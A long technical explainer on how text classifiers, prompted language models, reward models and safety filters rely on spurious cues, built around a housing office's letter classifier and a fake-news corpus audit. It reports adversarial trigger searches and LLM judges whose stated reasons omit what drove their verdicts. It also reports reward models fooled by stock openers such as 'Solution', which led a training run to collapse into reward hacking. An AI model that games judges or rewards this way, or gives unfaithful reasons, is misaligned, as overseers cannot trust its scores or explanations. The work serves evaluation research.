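The 2020 model's consistency was 39.0% on the contrast set for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, report 53.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama 3.3. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the figures don't show how hard the sets are now.

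### Searching for words that move the prediction

A program can also search for cues that nobody has suspected. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for single words that changed the predictions of SNLI classifiers when inserted before any hypothesis. The results show which cues the classifiers had learned from SNLI.

The search starts by placing a neutral word such as "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch. Let e be that word's embedding and g the average gradient, with respect to e, of the loss for the label the search is meant to produce. Replacing the word with another whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by approximately (e′ − e) · g. The program inserts the word with the lowest value of this expression and repeats the calculation on new batches.

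For entailed pairs, the words the search found included "nobody", "never", "sad" and "championship". Any one of them reduced accuracy on these pairs from about 90% to below 2% in three classifiers, one of which was not used in the search. With "nobody", one classifier labelled 99.4% of the entailed pairs as contradictions.

These words closely matched the known artifacts in SNLI, where "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. To check the link in the other direction, Wallace and colleagues inserted words chosen only for their high PMI. One of them, "tv", reduced one classifier's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.5%.

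Words like "tv" and "championship" are better evidence than "nobody", which can change the meaning of the hypothesis and so make the original label doubtful. The search inserts the same word into every hypothesis, so it can't increase the overlap between a particular premise and its hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is why it rarely turned other predictions into entailment.

### Unnatural texts and missing abilities

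A model may fail on a constructed set because the sentences are odd or hard, and human scores can help show whether that is the reason. On HANS, crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% another study found for MNLI, so the set is harder. But they did about equally well where the overlap rule gave the right label (75%) and where it gave the wrong one (77%), while almost all the models' errors came where the rule was wrong. On the IMDB contrast set, people scored 93.9%, compared with 94.3% on the original reviews, so harder texts don't explain BERT's drop of nearly ten points.

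A good score on test examples written by a language model is only weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on the cue, because such examples can be too easy. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edits for two reading-comprehension datasets. NLP researchers generally judged that its edits followed the guidelines better than the human ones did, but the edits were easier for the models being tested, and the ranking of the models changed. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that models often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test set.

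The other possibility is that the model never acquired the ability the test requires. McCoy and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built like HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size. The models then did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so can't tell who paid whom. The others were able to learn the distinction, but MNLI alone had provided too little training signal for it.

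To test whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers withheld some sentence types from the added data. BERT did well on some of the withheld types but scored 0% on passive sentences where the correct label was entailment. The passive examples in the added data were all labelled non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned the new shortcut of labelling passives that way.

### Scores that change from run to run

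The same training procedure can produce one model that passes such a test and another that fails it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but their scores on the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

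*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these models, which found that those using grammar and those relying on shared words had ended up in separate regions of the space of possible weights. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about BERT in general. An office that only wants to judge the classifier it will use can test that one, but it has to repeat the test whenever it retrains.

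Template sets make the swings in score between training runs larger, because a model tends to get near-identical examples all right or all wrong, as *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out. If the results on any two of n examples have a correlation of ρ across training runs, the average score varies as much as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent examples. For 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent examples. Using more varied sentences and several training runs helps much more than adding sentences from the same template.

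### Cues the set does not cover

A conflict set can reveal reliance on the cue it targets, but a high score doesn't rule out reliance on other cues. Gardner and colleagues note the same limit for contrast sets, which they say have only negative predictive power.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on one unusual test set also do well on others. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 NLI examples and scored them on seven other sets at many points during training. Scores tend to rise together as a model learns the task, so the researchers subtracted the score predicted by the model's ordinary accuracy before correlating the remainders. Some pairs of sets correlated positively for one model and negatively for another, with no clear trend by model size or training data.

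Two test sets aimed at the same cue can give different results. In both HANS and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs, shared words do not predict the label. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model averaged 59.3% on HANS and 48.6% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 61.5% on HANS and 66.9% on PAWS.

### Choosing between a conflict set and a substitution test

The choice between a substitution test and a conflict set, in which the cue points to the wrong label, depends first on whether the cue can be swapped without changing the correct label. City names usually can, so a substitution test suits them. Word overlap, text length and negation are much harder to change without changing something else, so a conflict set usually suits them better. Unlike a substitution test, a conflict set needs correct labels, but it measures actual errors. If its examples are selected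 from existing texts, it measures those errors on text that people really wrote.

For "Leeds", the office can combine the two by swapping the city in the 24 letters that the classifier wrongly marked as urgent. At the 8% error rate for other letters, the classifier would have made about 6 errors among the 80, so there are about 18 too many. Replacing "Leeds" with "Bradford" should correct roughly 18 of the 24 if the city name causes the whole excess, and almost none if the thank-you notes cause it.

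## Measuring the loss when the data change

The number of errors a spurious cue causes depends on how often it appears in the texts being classified and how often it points to the right label in them. Suppose the housing office's classifier marks every letter that mentions Leeds as urgent. In the old letters, 80% of those were urgent, so the classifier gets 80% of them right. Once every branch forwards its post normally, perhaps only half of the Leeds letters are urgent, and accuracy on them falls to 50%.

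The fall in overall accuracy is this 30-point loss multiplied by the share of letters that mention Leeds. If those letters remain 4% of the mail, overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points, which the office could easily miss. If they make up 40%, it falls by 12 points, although the classifier's reliance on the name has not changed.

A larger share of Leeds letters can also lower accuracy by itself. Suppose the classifier gets 92% of the other letters right:

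| Leeds letters as a share of the mail | Accuracy if 80% of them are urgent | Accuracy if 50% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| 40% | 87.2% | 75.2% |

An office that measured 91.5% on its old letters and then 75.2% in use would see a drop of about 16 points. Twelve of those points come from the broken link between Leeds and urgency, and the other four from receiving more of the kind of letter on which the classifier was already weaker.

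### Worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy is an average over groups of letters, weighted by their size. Dividing the letters by label and by whether they mention Leeds gives four groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Share of old letters | Share if half the Leeds letters are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, urgent | 100% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Leeds, not urgent | 0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| No Leeds, urgent | 92% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
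| No Leeds, not urgent | 92% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the second column, is 0% before and after the change. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below that figure, whatever the mix of groups. The office can therefore find the worst case from its old letters without guessing what future mail will look like. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of comparison across subgroups a stratified evaluation.

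Worst-group accuracy covers only the cues used to define the groups. It is also noisy when groups are small, because the lowest of several scores is often low by chance. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and the test set has 20 texts per group, the lowest score will be 80% or less about three times in four. The office should also report each group's size and the overall accuracy, since a rare group may matter little in practice.

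### Removing the giveaways from a news corpus

The ISOT corpus contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely score above 0.98 in F1. In September 2026, an independent researcher published *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of these scores.

Most of the real articles open with a city and "(Reuters)". This tag appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The subject labels also separate the two classes, because real articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones under six other headings. *FakeSwarm* (2023) noted the tag and removed it, but described the subject labels as useless for telling the classes apart.

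The audit used logistic regression to measure how much each giveaway contributed:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only | 1.000 |
| Title and text | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, Reuters tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |
| Both removed, and the 1,000 strongest words deleted | 0.926 |

Although 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, removing these duplicates and the tag lowered the score by only 1.2 points in total. Even without the opening datelines, "Washington" was still among the strongest words, along with "said", "video", "getty" and the days of the week. Deleting the 1,000 strongest words, and every word pair containing one of them, still left a score that many developers would accept. The cleaning had also removed every digit, so the classifier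 did not need numbers.

The remaining cues came from house style. Reuters attributes its statements and names the day of the week, while the flagged websites embed videos and credit their pictures to Getty Images. These habits affect so many words that the classifier reached an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 training articles. Deleting every place name and number from this corpus would still leave a classifier many ways to recognise the publisher.

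### Testing on new topics and later dates

The audit then tested classifiers on articles that differed from the training set in topic or date. For the topic split, the classifiers were trained on real articles about politics and fake articles from three subject headings, then tested on real articles about world news and fake articles from the other three headings. For the time split, they were trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones.

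The table compares the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after removing the subject labels, the tag and the duplicates. The text below explains the last two measures.

| Measure | Random split | New topics | Later articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles in the test set | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| F1, linear | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1, DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.2592 | 0.9922 |
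| Prior-matched F1, linear | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Prior-matched F1, DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.6886 | 0.9985 |
| Average precision, linear | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| Average precision, DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.9999 |

DistilBERT was better on the random split and much worse on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. A developer would have had no warning, because its validation F1 was 0.9995. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, which is unavoidable when nobody has labelled articles on the new topics. The pattern held over five runs, with F1 averaging 0.9999 on validation and 0.26 on new topics.

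### Separating class balance from lost discrimination

The F1 scores for the random and topic splits aren't directly comparable, because fake articles made up 46.1% of one test set and 11.9% of the other. When fake articles are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms per fake article found, which lowers precision and F1.

Prior-matched F1 corrects for this. The auditor keeps all the fake articles in the new test set and draws a random sample of the real ones, sized so that fake articles again make up 46.1% of the set. The auditor then averages F1 over 20 such samples. This correction raises the linear classifier's F1 on new topics from 0.807 to 0.943.

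*Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives a formula that avoids the sampling. If t is the true-positive rate (recall), f the false-positive rate and π the chosen share of positive examples, then

F1(π) = 2t / [2t + f(1 − π)/π + (1 − t)]

On the random split, the linear classifier found 98.8% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the real ones. On new topics, its scores imply that it found 95.0% and wrongly flagged about 5.5%. Combining each pair of rates with each class balance gives four F1 scores:

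| Rates measured on | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| New topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The audit attributes most of the fall in F1 from 0.990 to 0.807 to the changed class balance and a decision threshold that no longer suited the data. The table shows that the class balance alone would have lowered F1 by less than two points. The time split supports this, since it had a similar share of fake articles and an F1 of 0.977. Most of the fall came from a roughly tenfold rise in false alarms, which lower F1 much more when fake articles are rare.

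A different threshold can reduce false alarms if the classifier still gives fake articles higher scores than real ones. In the audit, the best threshold would have raised F1 on new topics to 0.889 for the linear classifier and 0.802 for DistilBERT. Finding that threshold would require labelled articles on those topics.

Average precision measures the ranking without choosing a threshold. It sorts the test texts by score and lowers the threshold one step at a time. If P is the precision at step m and R the recall, then

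AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) · Pₘ

Suppose a classifier ranks five letters by urgency, and the two urgent ones come first and third. Precision is 1 at the first urgent letter and 2/3 at the second. Each urgent letter accounts for half of the recall, so average precision is the mean of these two values, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.

Average precision depends on class balance, contrary to the audit's claim. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated each negative score 99 times. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while the AUC, which depends only on how well the classifier ranks positives against negatives, stayed at 0.866. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes versions of precision-based measures that do not depend on class balance.

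The topic and time splits allow a fairer comparison because fake articles made up 11.9% of one test set and 11.3% of the other. The linear classifier's average precision fell from 0.996 on later articles to 0.948 on new topics, and DistilBERT's fell from almost 1 to 0.871. The small difference in class balance can't explain these gaps, so both classifiers were worse at ranking fake articles above real ones when the topics were new.

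### From ISOT to short claims

The split by time caused almost no loss, probably because the publishers kept the same house style throughout the period. The topic split also kept much of that style, since every real article in its test set came from Reuters. To change the source, the audit trained the classifiers on all the ISOT articles and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

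On LIAR, all three classifiers performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. None matched the 56% accuracy of a rule that labels every statement real. But LIAR differs from ISOT in length as well as source. Its statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the ISOT articles, so even a classifier that had learned something about unreliable journalism might fail on them.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) used articles for both training and testing. The study trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on ISOT, where it and two simple word-based classifiers each scored an F1 of 1.000. On WELFake, a collection of news articles from four sources, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was 50.1%, while labelling every article fake would have scored about 55%. This supports the audit, but some of the study's F1 scores can't be right. It reports a macro F1 (the average over both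 classes) of 0.006 alongside an accuracy of 50% on a balanced set, where even giving the same answer every time would produce a macro F1 of 0.33.

ISOT is an extreme case because all its real articles come from one agency. The audit also has a single author and covers one training corpus. Its findings are strong evidence about ISOT, but other collections need their own tests. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) flags six datasets of claims and six of longer passages in which certain keywords predict the label suspiciously well.

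### News from unfamiliar websites

RoBERTa was much less accurate when Zhou and colleagues tested it on articles from websites absent from its training data. Across five random splits, its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which websites they held out. It did best on websites whose articles it represented similarly to those from training websites with the same label. A single split by source can therefore give a very misleading result.

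Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found similar losses even after deleting about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, such as "Daily Dot". The AUC of a classifier based on single words and word pairs fell from 0.97 to 0.72 on unseen sites. They suggest that the classifier may have used other traces of a publisher, such as the *New York Times*'s custom of calling the president "Mr." On another dataset, the AUC of a classifier based on features like readability and sentiment fell less, from 0.80 to 0.73, but it started lower.

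They also compared errors across groups of websites. All five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative sites more often than those from credible liberal ones, though for one the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The classifier with the highest F1, 0.42, had a gap of 40 percentage points. Another had an F1 of 0.39 and a gap of 10 points. A developer who compared only the average scores would have chosen the first, even though its errors were much more concentrated on credible conservative sites.

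The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers do worse on articles published after their training data. Two of Bozarth and Budak's text classifiers did worse on later articles than on a random split. Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers trained on 2018 articles on each month of 2019 and found no clear relation between accuracy and the time gap between training and test articles. They still recommend splitting by date, because a major event or a longer gap could have a larger effect.

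### COVID-19 tweets from another collection

In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models on the COVID-19 dataset described earlier, whose real posts came from official accounts. They tested the models on a small set of COVID-19 tweets from another collection. Their main measure was weighted F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. RoBERTa-large scored 98.1% on the original test set and 33.7% on the new tweets. No model or training method in this comparison scored above 38.2% on the new tweets.

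The class balance had changed here as well, from 48% fake to 14%. In a separate analysis over five runs, the classifier labelled 99% of the fake new tweets and about 80% of the real ones as fake, so only 17% of the tweets it flagged were fake. At the original class balance, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 58%, compared with 98% on the original test set. The smaller share of fake tweets therefore explains part of the fall, but the classifier had also stopped recognising most real tweets.

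We would expect this error from a classifier that has learned to recognise health agencies' bulletins, because few tweets by ordinary users read like one. But Bang and colleagues did not test which words their classifier used. The meaning of the labels had also changed, since the fake posts in the original dataset had been fact-checked, whereas annotators of the new collection judged how far a tweet appeared to contain false information.

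A baseline that labels every tweet in the new test set as real would get a weighted F1 of about 80%. When Bang and colleagues trained on only the 64 examples that seemed most helpful, the score on the new tweets rose from 33.7% to 54.3%, still well below that baseline. They had used some labelled tweets from the new collection to choose those examples.

Counting the predicted labels can reveal this type of failure before anyone has labelled the new texts. In an Urdu news dataset that Haroon studied, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on that dataset labelled 99.7% of the articles in another collection as fake. In the second collection, both fake and real articles averaged about 165 words, so the model may have learned to treat long articles as fake.

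Haroon also cut the articles in the first dataset to 50 words and retrained the model, but its F1 fell only slightly, from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't rule out reliance on length, because many real articles would still be shorter than the shortened fake ones.

### When a stable cue does no harm

If a cue stays linked to the label, relying on it may be the most accurate choice. Suppose a classifier that ignores city names would classify 75% of Leeds letters correctly. Marking every Leeds letter urgent is more accurate only while more than 75% of them are urgent. The office can estimate the current share by labelling 100 recent Leeds letters, which gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, enough to tell 80% from 50%.

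Similarly, a classifier that recognises publishers is useful if it is only used on text from publishers in its training data, but a list of reliable and unreliable websites would do the same job and be easier to correct. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the classifier is needed for websites that aren't yet on such a list, where recognising known publishers doesn't help.

A cue can be stable throughout the test period and still fail later. The ISOT time split mostly covers 2016 and 2017, so its near-perfect scores don't show how well a classifier would perform if Reuters changed its style or a fake news site copied it.

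### Equal validation scores, unequal errors

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a classifier that does well in validation may fail in use. One, which they call a structural failure, is a conflict between the training data and the task. For example, an image classifier learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that might not be visible in the lesion, so a classifier that ignored them could score lower in validation.

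The other reason is underspecification, meaning the training procedure can produce many models with almost the same validation score. Some may rely on a spurious cue, and the developer can't tell which ones from the score. Which model the developer gets then depends partly on arbitrary choices in the procedure, such as the random starting weights.

Researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI, changing only the random seeds. All 100 models had between 83.4% and 84.4% accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, but their scores on HANS and other tests of specific weaknesses varied much more.

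The random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning both affected the results, though McCoy and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its HANS score was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best validation score would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS. Scores on tests of different weaknesses were also mostly weakly correlated with each other.

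A model can sometimes be accurate without relying on the cue. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how much each model relied on links between gender and occupation. That reliance had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy. Developers could therefore look for a model that relies less on the cue without losing much accuracy.

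The housing office can train its classifier perhaps ten times with different random seeds and score each version on both ordinary and conflicting letters. If the scores on conflicting letters vary widely, it can choose a version that does well on them, then confirm the choice on conflicting letters it hasn't used. If every version does badly, as DistilBERT did on new topics in all five runs, more seeds are unlikely to help, and the office needs different data or a different training method.

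### Choosing how to split the data

The test set should differ from the training set in the same way that the texts in use will. Bozarth and Budak recommend testing on later texts if a classifier will run for a long time, and on unseen websites if it will judge new ones. For the housing office, the main options are:

| Split | How to make it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Put all letters from one tenant, adviser or referring agency on the same side | Accuracy on letters from new senders |
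| Place | Train on all branches but one, test on that one, and repeat for each branch | Accuracy at a new branch |
| Topic | Keep one type of problem, such as damp or lifts, out of training | Accuracy on a new type of problem |
| Time | Train on earlier letters and test on later ones | Accuracy if the future changes as the recent past did |

Splitting the data by place doesn't necessarily test whether a classifier relies on a place name. If the office keeps every letter that mentions Leeds out of training, the classifier can't learn the link between Leeds and urgency. Testing on those letters would show how well the other words work for Leeds tenants, but the office would still need substitution tests and conflicting letters to check a classifier trained on all branches. Holding out Hull is more informative about the Leeds cue, because the classifier can learn the cue in training and then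 has to judge urgent letters that lack it.

Some collections can't be split by source because every example of one class comes from the same source. In ISOT, every real article comes from Reuters, so holding out Reuters would leave no real articles for training. A landlord whose urgent letters all came from one branch would have the same problem, and would first need to collect urgent letters from other branches.

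The office should remove duplicates before splitting and repeat the split with different groups held out, reporting the lowest score as well as the average. For each test set, it should report the share of urgent letters and the true- and false-positive rates, so that readers can calculate F1 at another class balance. The validation letters should also come from a branch, topic or period absent from training, and the final test letters from one absent from both training and validation. Otherwise, the office could choose its classifier using a validation score as misleading as DistilBERT's 0.9995.

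## Prompted language models, reward models and probes as classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far were small models fine-tuned on labelled texts. An office that wants a classifier in 2026 might instead ask a large language model whether each letter is urgent, without training anything. AI developers also use probes, safety filters that flag harmful text, and reward models that score a language model's answers during its training. All of these can rely on spurious cues, but the tester often can't see the data the cues came from.

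### Whether larger models ignore place names

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, fine-tuned BERT and three larger Llama models on the same data with planted cues. Their benchmark has seven types of cue in three classes. An occurrence cue is a word, one of its synonyms or a member of a category. A style cue is formal or casual language, or the style of a famous author. A concept cue is a remark on another subject, such as a beer's smell when the task is to rate its feel in the mouth.

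The category cue was a place name in the first sentence of each text, given as the place where the author wrote it. The more positive the label, the more often the place was a country instead of a city. In the conflict set, more positive labels appeared more often with cities. The table gives macro F1 on texts labelled with one of four emotions, first with the cue as in training and then on the conflict set.

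| Model | The word "honestly" | Country or city | Formal or casual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.834 / 0.353 | 0.845 / 0.418 | 0.805 / 0.313 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.761 / 0.442 | 0.740 / 0.721 | 0.707 / 0.348 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.675 / 0.565 | 0.718 / 0.708 | 0.754 / 0.398 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.714 / 0.485 | 0.778 / 0.767 | 0.735 / 0.421 |
| A2R, a robust training method | 0.530 / 0.380 | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.509 / 0.220 |

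The Llama models barely used the place names but scored much lower when the style was misleading. The test texts named only places that were absent from training, so a model that had learned particular names, such as "Leeds", would still have passed the place-name test.

A2R bases its prediction on sentences it selects, so it could leave out the one with the place name, whereas style affects every sentence. Larger models were not reliably more robust. On Yelp reviews, a misleading "honestly" cut Llama 2 13B's score from 0.723 to 0.161, but the 7B version's score only fell from 0.514 to 0.472. These models date from 2024 or earlier and learned the cues through fine-tuning, so the benchmark doesn't show how a prompted model would behave.

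### Cues from the examples in a prompt

A user can show a language model a few labelled examples in the prompt and ask it to label a new text. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. With so few examples, a word can easily appear with only one label by chance. Suppose the housing office's prompt contains four urgent and four non-urgent letters. If a word unrelated to urgency occurs in exactly two of the eight, the chance both have the same label is 3/7, or 43%.

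Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models pick up such coincidences. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then to test texts with a different label. The table shows results for OPT, a family of language models from 2022, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and product reviews (CR).

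| Model | SST-2 accuracy, no cue | SST-2 drop, word | SST-2 drop, sentence | CR drop, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 points | 21.8 points | 49.8 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 points | 27.4 points | 58.6 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 points | 23.6 points | 49.2 points |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 points | 33.7 points | 34.6 points |

Adding the cue to the examples alone changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding it to the test texts alone changed it by less than 4. Most of the drop therefore came from having the cue in both.

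Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such cues. The SST-2 results mostly fit this conclusion, except in the last column. In another of their tasks, finding the director's name in a text, the drop caused by a word cue shrank from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest.

Using more examples generally reduced the effect, but choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not. In a prompt with eight examples, having the cue in one did more damage than having it in four, so the office can't dismiss a word because it appears only once in the prompt.

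### Separating the prompt from earlier training

A prompted model may also associate "Leeds" with urgency because of its pretraining or later training by its developer. The office can separate the two sources by changing the city in the example letters. For each version of the prompt, it replaces "Bradford" with "Leeds" in the same 200 new letters and records the average change in the log-odds of "urgent". These are invented results:

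| Example letters in the prompt | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | +0.20 |
| "Leeds" in two urgent letters | +1.10 |
| "Leeds" in two non-urgent letters | −0.60 |

If the two sources add up, earlier training contributes b and the prompt contributes c in one version and −c in the other. Then b + c = 1.10 and b − c = −0.60, so b = 0.25 and c = 0.85. The result without examples, 0.20, is close to this estimate of b. Most of the effect comes from the prompt, and the office can remove that part by using example letters that don't name a city. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the office can compare the share of letters marked urgent.

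The office can also swap all the labels on the example letters to test whether the model learned a link between a word and a label from them. If the predictions stay the same, the model can't have learned such a link, and its criteria for urgency did not come from the examples.

The office should also repeat the test with the examples in several random orders. Tang and colleagues found that a cue had the largest effect at the end of a text and the smallest at random positions, so a result from one arrangement may not hold for another.

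### A year changes the verdict, but the stated reason omits it

Researchers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six such models pairs of answers, labelled one answer as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. Nothing in the prompt linked a year with quality, so any preference for one year came from earlier training.

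In 100 pairs of creative texts, all six judges favoured whichever text was labelled 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often they chose the first text by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. For factual explanations, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points. There is some reason to prefer a recent explanation, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but much less reason to prefer a recent story.

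The judges also had to give a reason for each choice. On the creative texts, four of the six never mentioned the date, and the other two mentioned it in 1% and 5% of cases. On factual explanations, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it about half the time, yet their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points.

A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what determined its choice, because the model generates the reason as more text, which need not describe the computation behind the choice. Two answers nearly always differ in clarity or detail, so the model can give a plausible reason whatever determined its choice. If the model writes its verdict first, the reason can't have affected the verdict. A model might also mention a date that made no difference. The office can use the reasons to get ideas about which words to test, but it needs to swap those words to find out whether they affect the verdict.

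These judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is somewhat newer, also failed many of the number edits described earlier.

### Length, lists and stock phrases in reward models

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, using

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

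If formatting an answer as a list adds 1 to its score, the reward model will prefer the list with a probability of 0.73 when the two answers are otherwise equal. The harm can then grow during training, because a language model rewarded for lists can write more of them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that training against a reward model greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. This feedback is missing when a classifier treats repair requests that mention Leeds as more urgent, because tenants don't move there to get faster repairs.

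In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a substitution test on four reward models and three language-model judges. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so both answers in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

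The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, so the researchers could look there for the source of the models' preferences. When only one of two answers was a list, annotators had preferred the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it just 54.4% of the time, so the models may have developed a much stronger preference from a weak association in the data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model developed a strong preference for a format even when biased examples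 made up less than 1% of its training data.

Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of correct answers, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long. A tester should therefore look for an effect in both directions.

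The models' accuracy at ranking a correct answer above a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with the stock phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A user might reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge, but not a wrong answer over a hedged correct one. Fein and colleagues also tested the five models on questions that each could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

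Other phrases can earn a reward without any answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a training run collapsed. The language model was producing little more than openers such as "Solution", and its judge kept marking them as correct.

Conflict sets also exist for reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, which controls for style. Word and pattern searches also work on preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in the safety part of one benchmark, but they did not test whether any reward model relied on these refusals.

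### False alarms from alarming words

A safety filter may learn to treat words such as "murder" and "kill" as signs of harm, even in harmless phrases such as "murder a song" or "kill a computer process". Testing for this requires harmless texts that contain such words and harmless texts that don't, because some filters flag almost everything, with or without these words.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked prompted language models to flag harmful items from seven benchmarks, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. These are some of the results:

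| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama flagged most of its inputs, so its false alarms are little evidence that particular words triggered them. But the more balanced Qwen and Gemma models raised more false alarms on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, than on a set of ordinary dialogue. Filters trained specifically for this task raised fewer false alarms overall, but several missed more harm of kinds they were not designed to cover.

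*Exstill* (2026) reports that three dedicated filters, two versions of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless prompts. On the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench, which seem toxic but aren't, Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% to 82.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The developer's own two filters flagged 7.2% and 14.9%, so a high rate is avoidable. Because these are the hardest prompts, the rates on them can't predict the rate in everyday use.

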